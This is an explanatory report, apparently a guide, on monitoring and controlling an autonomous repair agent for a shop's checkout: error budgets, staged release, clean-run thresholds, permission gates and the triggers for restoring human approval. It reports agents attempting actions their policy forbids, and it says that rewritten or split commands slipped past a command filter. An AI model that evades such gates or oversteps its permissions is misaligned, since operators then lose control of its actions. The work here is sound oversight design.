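These thresholds suit services with thousands of requests an hour. One failed checkout run uses 25% of the monthly budget, so every failure would set off all three alerts. Even if the agent were exactly on target, the alerts would page somebody about four times a month, with no more information than a plain notice of each failure.

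The shop could instead calculate the burn rate over a week, with about 93 incidents, and raise an alert at three failures, a burn rate of just over 3. An agent on target would trigger this alert in about 7% of weeks. An agent whose success rate had fallen to 98% would trigger it in 29% of weeks, and one whose rate had fallen to 90% would trigger it in more than 99%. The alert therefore detects a sudden breakdown within days but often misses a gradual decline, so the shop also needs the quarterly count or the CUSUM chart. Coralogix recommends using burn-rate alerts at this volume only after testing them on past data, and considers a warning based on the remaining error budget safer.

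Google also suggests generating artificial traffic. The shop could run a few seeded incidents every hour on the test copy of the checkout, which might expose a bad model update before many customers noticed. It should keep those results separate from the live ones, because successful artificial runs would otherwise lower the measured failure rate for the live checkout.

A service-level objective also can't detect incidents that never reach the agent. If the alert software breaks, the agent receives no incidents, so it records no failures and its error budget stays full. The shop averages 13 incidents a day, so a whole day without one probably means the trigger is broken, unless the shop has paused its releases.

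### Should harmful changes use the same budget?

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' agents, uses a single budget for every kind of failure, which makes it easy to explain. Scope violations, policy breaches and cost overruns count against the budget alongside ordinary failures, and the agent's autonomy shrinks as the budget runs down.

But it also counts all failures equally. Four timeouts give an engineer four incidents to handle, while four bad deletions could lose dozens of genuine orders, yet both use exactly the monthly budget. If an agent stopped timing out, it could delete more orders without exceeding that budget. At one harmful run in 100, it could do damage 48 times in a year and still meet its target.

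A separate hard limit prevents that exchange. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum safety conditions that an agent must meet however good its average performance is, and does not combine the agent's results into one score. One example condition is that a coding agent never attempts a catastrophic action, so an attempt would violate it even if a control blocked the action. The paper is a working draft and sets no numerical limits.

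If the limit were zero harmful changes, the shop would exceed it in a third of all months even at a harmful-change rate of 0.1%. A wrongly edited label would also count the same as 300 lost orders.

Severity weighting addresses the second problem by giving worse failures more points. Suppose a timeout counts as one point and the monthly budget is four. If a lost order counts as two points, the agent can lose two orders in a month without exceeding the budget. If it counts as five, a single lost order exceeds the budget, so the weighting acts as a hard limit on lost orders. Most of the argument is therefore about the weights. The shop has little data for setting them, and a manager who wants to keep the agent running has a reason to set them low.

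*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) combines the two methods. It considers only plans that satisfy mandatory security, policy and service-level constraints, and weighs an agent's expected benefit against computing cost, human attention and the expected loss from failure. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a software package for monitoring agents, also applies both methods to policy violations. Each violation uses up error budget, and in the package's example of a staged release, a single violation triggers an immediate return to the previous version.

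A combination seems best for the checkout too. The shop can list a few outcomes that it won't trade off against anything else, such as a permanently lost order, a restored security hole or an unauthorised permission change. A single occurrence of any of these should start an investigation. Google says that it may make sense to investigate every failure when single requests are valuable, because a budget alert would come too late. The shop can use severity weights to rank smaller harms, such as a pool left at the wrong size for an hour. Every harmful run would still count as a failure in the ordinary budget, and what happens to the agent's permissions afterwards is a separate decision.

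### Published targets

The shop has little published data to help it choose its targets. *AgentSLA* (2025) reported that no formal way of writing service-level agreements for AI agents existed yet, and proposed a language for writing them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require "statistically significant success rates" before an agent at Google can act without approval, but they don't say what rate is high enough.

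Microsoft gives example numbers for AI agents in general. The last column applies them to the checkout, assuming 12 tool calls per run.

| Indicator | Example target | What it would mean for 400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 99.5% | Two failures a month |
| Correct choice of tool | 99.9% | About five wrong calls a month |
| Compliance with policy | 100% | No violations |
| Average cost per task | Under $0.50 | Under $200 a month |

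The package is a public preview, and its documentation contains no production data supporting these targets. The targets also vary between examples. One example sets task success at 95%, and the limit on factual errors is 1% in a table but 5% in a code sample. The first two targets conflict unless the agent recovers from some of its wrong calls, because five wrong calls could cause five runs to fail. The cost target looks low for difficult repairs, since trials in Incident-Arena cost $1.46 on average even at the lowest reasoning setting.

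There is also little evidence from live systems. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 operations systems built on language models and found only two that could make changes without approval. The evidence for Nissist was a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and STRATUS had only benchmark results. Neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. The only one in the wider literature that Zhao and colleagues reviewed was a 15-month comparison by the developers of Narya, an older system limited to preventive repairs.

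### Comparing the agent with people

Whether a 98% success rate is an improvement depends on how well engineers handle the same incidents. On DBA-Bench's test problems, human administrators made safe repairs about five times as often as the best automated system, although newer agents may have narrowed the gap.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI-generated hypotheses about the cause of an incident cut Google's mean time to mitigate by 10% in a randomised comparison, and that AI-assembled dashboards cut it by roughly 44% for the incidents they supported. Both figures compare engineers who had AI help with engineers who didn't, so they don't measure how an agent performs alone. They also rely on the mean, which has the weaknesses Davidovič describes, though random assignment and Google's large number of incidents make the 10% figure more credible.

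A simple script is another useful baseline. Tian and colleagues tested a fixed set of repair rules with no language model, which scored 33.5 out of 100 for finding and repairing faults, better than 17 of the 18 combinations of agent and model. Yet users had 11% more failed or slow requests with the script than when nobody intervened, so a high repair score didn't mean better service. For the checkout, the baseline could be a rule that rolls back any release that triggers an alert within half an hour. If the agent isn't clearly better than that rule, the shop has little reason to accept its additional risks.

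For a human baseline, the shop can apply the same state check and deadline to repairs that engineers made before the agent was deployed. Comparing the agent with engineers' current work would be unfair to the engineers, because they now get mostly the cases that the agent escalated. A better method is to send a random one in ten incidents, about 40 a month, to an engineer. After a few months, the shop could compare typical repair times and detect large differences in success rates.

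Harmful changes are too rare to compare the agent with engineers on such a small sample. If engineers cause harm in 1% of incidents and the agent in 0.5%, the shop would need about 4,700 incidents handled by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many would take almost two years, even if the shop split all its incidents equally between them.

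## Deciding when to remove approval, and when to restore it

A full comparison with engineers would take almost two years, so the shop has to decide on less evidence. It can let the agent take one action without approval on a few storefronts, watch the results, and then extend or withdraw that permission.

### Five stages of release

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, recommends giving an agent more access and autonomy in phases. Operators should use continuous evaluation to decide whether to expand or reduce the agent's scope. Five stages would make sense for the checkout.

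| Stage | What the shop learns | What it still can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Whether the agent picks the right repair for known faults | How it handles new faults and live conditions |
| Shadow operation: the agent proposes and changes nothing | What it would do first in today's incidents | What its changes would do, and what it would do next |
| Approved actions | Real effects, tool faults and rollback times | How it performs without a reviewer |
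| Unsupervised action on a small share of low-consequence cases | Whether results get worse once nobody reviews the plans | The rate of rare harm, and results on large storefronts |
| Wider use | Results across the full mix of incidents | Harm too rare to appear in the runs so far |

Shadow operation mostly tests the agent's first decision. If the agent proposes a rollback but the engineer resizes the pool instead, the agent next sees the system as the engineer changed it, and the shop can't learn what the agent would have done after its rollback. During this stage, the agent's credentials should be read-only, so that a setup error can't allow it to carry out its proposals.

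Approved actions are useful evidence only if reviewers examine them before approving. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by its approval logs rather than its settings. If the logs show that people accept every plan by reflex, the agent belongs in a higher autonomy tier than the one it is configured for.

For the fourth stage, the shop could give the agent a random one in ten incidents, or 40 a month, all on small storefronts. Random selection keeps engineers from giving it only the easy ones. Collecting 59 clean runs would take six weeks and rule out only failure rates of 5% or more. This stage can show whether performance drops sharply without a reviewer, but the evidence for a much lower failure rate has to come from earlier stages.

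### Three promotion rules

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the move from L2 to L3 a critical step. It requires sustained, statistically significant success on expert-verified cases, high precision and reliability in a well-defined scenario, and robust safety controls. The required rigour rises with the risk of acting unsupervised. Google counts a repair as correct only if every detail matches the verified answer. If that answer is "roll back storefront 17 from 8.4 to 8.3", then "roll back the release" would fail. This strictly tests the agent's choice of repair, but it doesn't measure what happens after the change.

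Hsu and colleagues want an institution to set its minimum safety conditions, or "floors", before the test runs begin. In their example, a coding agent must never attempt a catastrophic action, must recognise out-of-scope cases often enough, and must never leave a tool in an unrecoverable state. The claim that the agent is reliable expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

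Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes software for controlling agents, derive their numbers from the failure rate an operator says it can tolerate.

| Type of action | Tolerated failure rate | Clean runs in a row | Approvals expected before that happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, tests, reads | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Shell commands, screen interaction | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Business logic, dependencies, merges | 2% | 149 | 965 |
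| Deployments, destructive commands, access changes | None | Never enough | |

The last column assumes an agent that fails exactly at the tolerated rate, and its numbers are larger because each rejection resets the count. The grouping is only a proposal, since the company's product applies one threshold to every type of action. The tolerances are also loose for a busy workflow, because a 2% failure rate at 400 runs a month means eight bad changes a month.

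The shop can combine the three rules by grading the agent on expert-verified cases, setting floors for outcomes it will never accept, and using the harm it can tolerate to calculate how many clean runs to require.

### The decision table

The shop decides to tolerate at most two wrong pool sizes, one wrong rollback and one wrong deletion a month. These add up to four, its whole monthly error budget, so they are upper limits, not expected results. With 400 uses of each action a month, the tolerated error rate is 0.5% for pool sizes and 0.25% each for rollbacks and deletions. The zero-failure calculation then gives 598 clean runs for pool sizes and 1,197 each for rollbacks and deletions.

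Time limits can also be calculated from the loss an operator will accept. If a large storefront takes 20 orders an hour and accepts losing five to one mistake, it has 15 minutes to detect and reverse the change. In the table, C marks a calculated threshold and J marks a judgement.

| Action | Required coverage | Clean runs | Fault tests | Attack tests | Detect within | Undo within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
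| Read logs, metrics and queue | Every data source (J) | 59 (C) | Stale and missing data (J) | 59 scenarios (C) | End of run (J) | Not applicable |
| Resize pool | All storefront types, shared pools (J) | 598 (C) | All eight faults (J) | 59 scenarios (C) | 5 minutes (C) | 10 minutes (C) |
| Roll back release | Sound releases, later security fixes (J) | 1,197 (C) | All eight faults (J) | 59 scenarios (C) | 5 minutes (C) | 10 minutes (C) |
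| Delete duplicates, copy saved | 59 cases with look-alike orders (C) | 1,197 (C) | All eight faults (J) | 59 scenarios (C) | Before the second batch of ten (C) | 1 hour (J) |
| Delete duplicates, no copy | Approval always (J) | | | | | |
| Escalate | Every reason to escalate (J) | 59 (C) | Paging tool fails (J) | 59 scenarios (C) | 2 minutes without a reply (J) | Not applicable |

Every C still depends on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. For example, the 15 minutes is calculated, but splitting it into five and ten is a choice. The figure of 59 applies only if the shop accepts a 5% failure rate.

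Here are invented results for two of the actions.

| Test | Resize pool | Delete duplicates, copy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 598 of 598 clean | 1,197 of 1,197 clean |
| Look-alike orders | Not applicable | 58 of 59 clean |
| Faults and attacks | All passed | All passed |
| Slowest detection | 4 minutes | One lost order never detected |
| Slowest undo | 1 minute | 20 minutes after detection |
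| **Decision** | **Remove approval on small storefronts** | **Keep approval** |

The only failure in 1,256 deletion runs was among the 59 runs in the most dangerous group, and the detector missed it. Pooling all the runs makes the result look excellent despite this failure. The actual risk may still be small. One failure in 59 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.8%, which would mean about two mishandled incidents a year if the shop has two look-alike incidents a month. A shop could reasonably accept that risk, but it should have said so before it saw the result.

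The shop could also narrow the operating envelope by having the gateway escalate every queue that contains similar entries with separate payments. An engineer might then see two deletions a month instead of 400, but the shop would have to test that rule too. Until all three mutations pass, an engineer still approves part of the repair, so the run isn't unsupervised. Once each mutation passes, the shop should test the three together, because the order of the steps matters.

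### What law and official guidance require

As of December 2026, none of the rules and guidance below sets a number of clean runs or a success rate for removing approval.

| Source | Status | Binding? | Relevance to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products | Yes, from those dates | Human oversight, logging, risk management |
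| NIST TEVV-Athlon | Initial public draft | No | A method for planning evaluations |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Published report | No | Describes obstacles to monitoring |
| Singapore's agent framework | Version 1.5, May 2026 | No | Approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Joint guidance from six cyber agencies | Published May 2026 | No | Low-risk tasks only, approval for high-impact actions |

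The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and Leaseurope, a leasing-industry federation, lists the two new start dates for those duties. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which warns companies not to treat it as a general pause. ComplexDiscovery points out that the Act's broader start date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

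Stand-alone high-risk uses under the EU AI Act include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* also lists critical infrastructure. An agent that helps run a power grid may therefore be high-risk, but one that repairs an online checkout probably isn't. Hsu and colleagues note that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems without defining levels of autonomy. The Act therefore doesn't settle which individual repairs need approval.

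In the US, the standards institute NIST has published methods rather than requirements. Pan and colleagues describe its TEVV-Athlon draft as a four-stage process: set objectives, design evaluations for the context, take measurements and question the evidence. Banks have even less to follow, because in April 2026 US regulators excluded agents from their guidance on model risk.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), advice to organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes an example from the software company Dayos, which scored its internal IT tickets by severity, reversibility and how practical human review would be. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, although the user who made the request confirms the result. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't touch the remaining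 10%, which include production deployments and permission changes.

The cyber agencies are stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced this guidance on 1 May. Under it, the shop would probably keep requiring approval for deletions and perhaps for release rollbacks.

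### Should tests or permission limits carry the weight?

The argument for hard limits is that they hold even when the model is wrong. IMDA prefers making a tool unavailable over prompting the agent not to use it. Taneja and Weber ran an agent on 53 sets of public instructions that a registry had cleared as safe. In 23 cases the agent tried an action that their policy never permits without approval, and their gate stopped it every time.

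Tightening a limit can also be easier than making the agent more reliable. Suppose the agent makes one bad deletion a month, and the gateway's check after each batch of ten keeps the loss to ten orders. The shop could halve the average monthly loss by changing one setting to reduce the batch size to five. Halving the failure rate would have the same effect, but the shop would need about 2,400 clean runs to demonstrate the lower rate.

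However, a limit works only if software can recognise the forbidden action. When Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in eight ways without changing their effect, their gate caught 52% of them on average. It caught none of the attacks that downloaded a script in one command and ran it in another. Limits also don't stop an agent from choosing badly among permitted actions, and only tests can estimate how often it does.

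Teams should rely more on hard limits when a single mistake would be unacceptable, and more on tests when they can tolerate a few mistakes. Where possible, the queue service or deployment system should enforce the limits, because a filter that only reads commands is easier to get around.

### Should some actions always need a person?

Taneja and Weber would permanently require approval for actions that can't be undone. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also want a person to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. A reviewer may know something that isn't in the logs, such as a planned sale that starts in ten minutes.

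One argument against requiring approval permanently is that reviewers may miss most harmful changes. If engineers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, approval would lower a harmful-change rate of 0.25% only to about 0.22%. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed agent with a tested safe state can be safer than one that depends on an unreliable human fallback.

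Waiting for approval also loses sales. If a typical storefront takes six orders an hour and each approval takes ten minutes, the shop could lose up to 400 purchases a month while broken releases wait to be rolled back. One wrong rollback that the shop detects and reverses in time would lose about five. This comparison favours unsupervised rollbacks, but it leaves out the risk of restoring a release with a security hole, which could do far more harm than the lost purchases.

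A permanent approval rule therefore makes most sense for actions that are both irreversible and rare. An engineer who reviews two deletions a month can study each one, but is likely to approve them by reflex if there are 400. The shop can let the agent roll back to releases with no known security holes and require approval for rollbacks to any other release.

Reviewers should also be tested. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless proposal, blocking it before it takes effect, and recording whether the reviewer noticed. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or modify proposals and how quickly they respond. For high-risk actions, it suggests asking for a written reason.

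### Changes that void the evidence

Pan and colleagues advise retesting whatever a change affects. This is harder to do for a new model than for ordinary software, because nobody can predict which behaviours will change.

| Change | Example | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier replaces the model | Everything, with a new count of clean runs |
| Prompt | New instructions for choosing a pool size | A sample of every action, and a new count for pool changes |
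| Tool | Queue service renames a field | Every action that uses the tool, its fault tests and its state checks |
| Permission | Agent gains access to all storefronts | Newly reachable targets, attack tests and the restore drill |
| System design | Orders move to another database | Actions on orders, detection, rollback and backups |

Hsu and colleagues would also void the claim if the operator removes a critical control or changes how several agents delegate work. IMDA warns that changing one agent can affect connected workflows, so the shop should check any other agent that reads the order queue.

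Because some changes go unnoticed, Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which a claim lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. The shop couldn't renew a claim monthly with live runs alone, because 1,197 runs take three months. The same number of runs on 20 copies of the checkout would take about two and a half days if each run lasts an hour.

The attack tests take much longer. A clean pass requires the full 200 attempts in each of 59 scenarios, which is 11,800 runs, or about 25 days on the same 20 copies. The shop can keep using the old model during that time. If the supplier has already withdrawn it, the shop should require human approval again until the new model passes.

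### Events that restore approval at once

Some events show that a safeguard has failed, and the shop shouldn't wait for a statistical pattern before it acts.

| Event | Where approval returns |
|---|---|
| A genuine order is permanently lost | All deletions |
| The agent restores a vulnerable release | All rollbacks |
| The agent uses a credential it wasn't given | Every action by that agent |
| An unexplained permission change appears | Every action by that agent |
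| The model changes without notice | Every action by that agent |
| The gateway, log or detector fails | Every workflow that depends on it |
| A restore drill fails | Every action that relies on that backup |

The gateway should make the switch automatically. If nobody is available to approve a change, the gateway should refuse it, as IMDA advises when human supervisors can't be reached. The scope of the switch matters because agents can share a weakness. Hsu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to platforms on which a company builds many agents. If the platform breaks its own limits, they consider the reliability claim for every agent on it void.

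Exceeding the error budget is a weaker signal, because an agent exactly on target will often have more than four failures by chance. The shop could investigate at five failures and restore approval at eight. An on-target agent would reach eight in about 5% of months, and an agent whose success rate had fallen to 98% would reach it in about 55%.

Restoring approval works only if engineers are ready to take over. They might face 13 plans a day for repairs they have hardly practised. The shop could require approval one day each month to keep engineers in practice and see whether they still reject any of the agent's plans.

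After the shop restores approval, a month without incidents isn't enough reason to remove it again, because reviewers may have caught the agent's mistakes. The shop should first find the cause of the failure, add varied versions of the failed case to its tests, and collect a new set of runs without errors. The agent can then go back to working on the small storefronts without approval.
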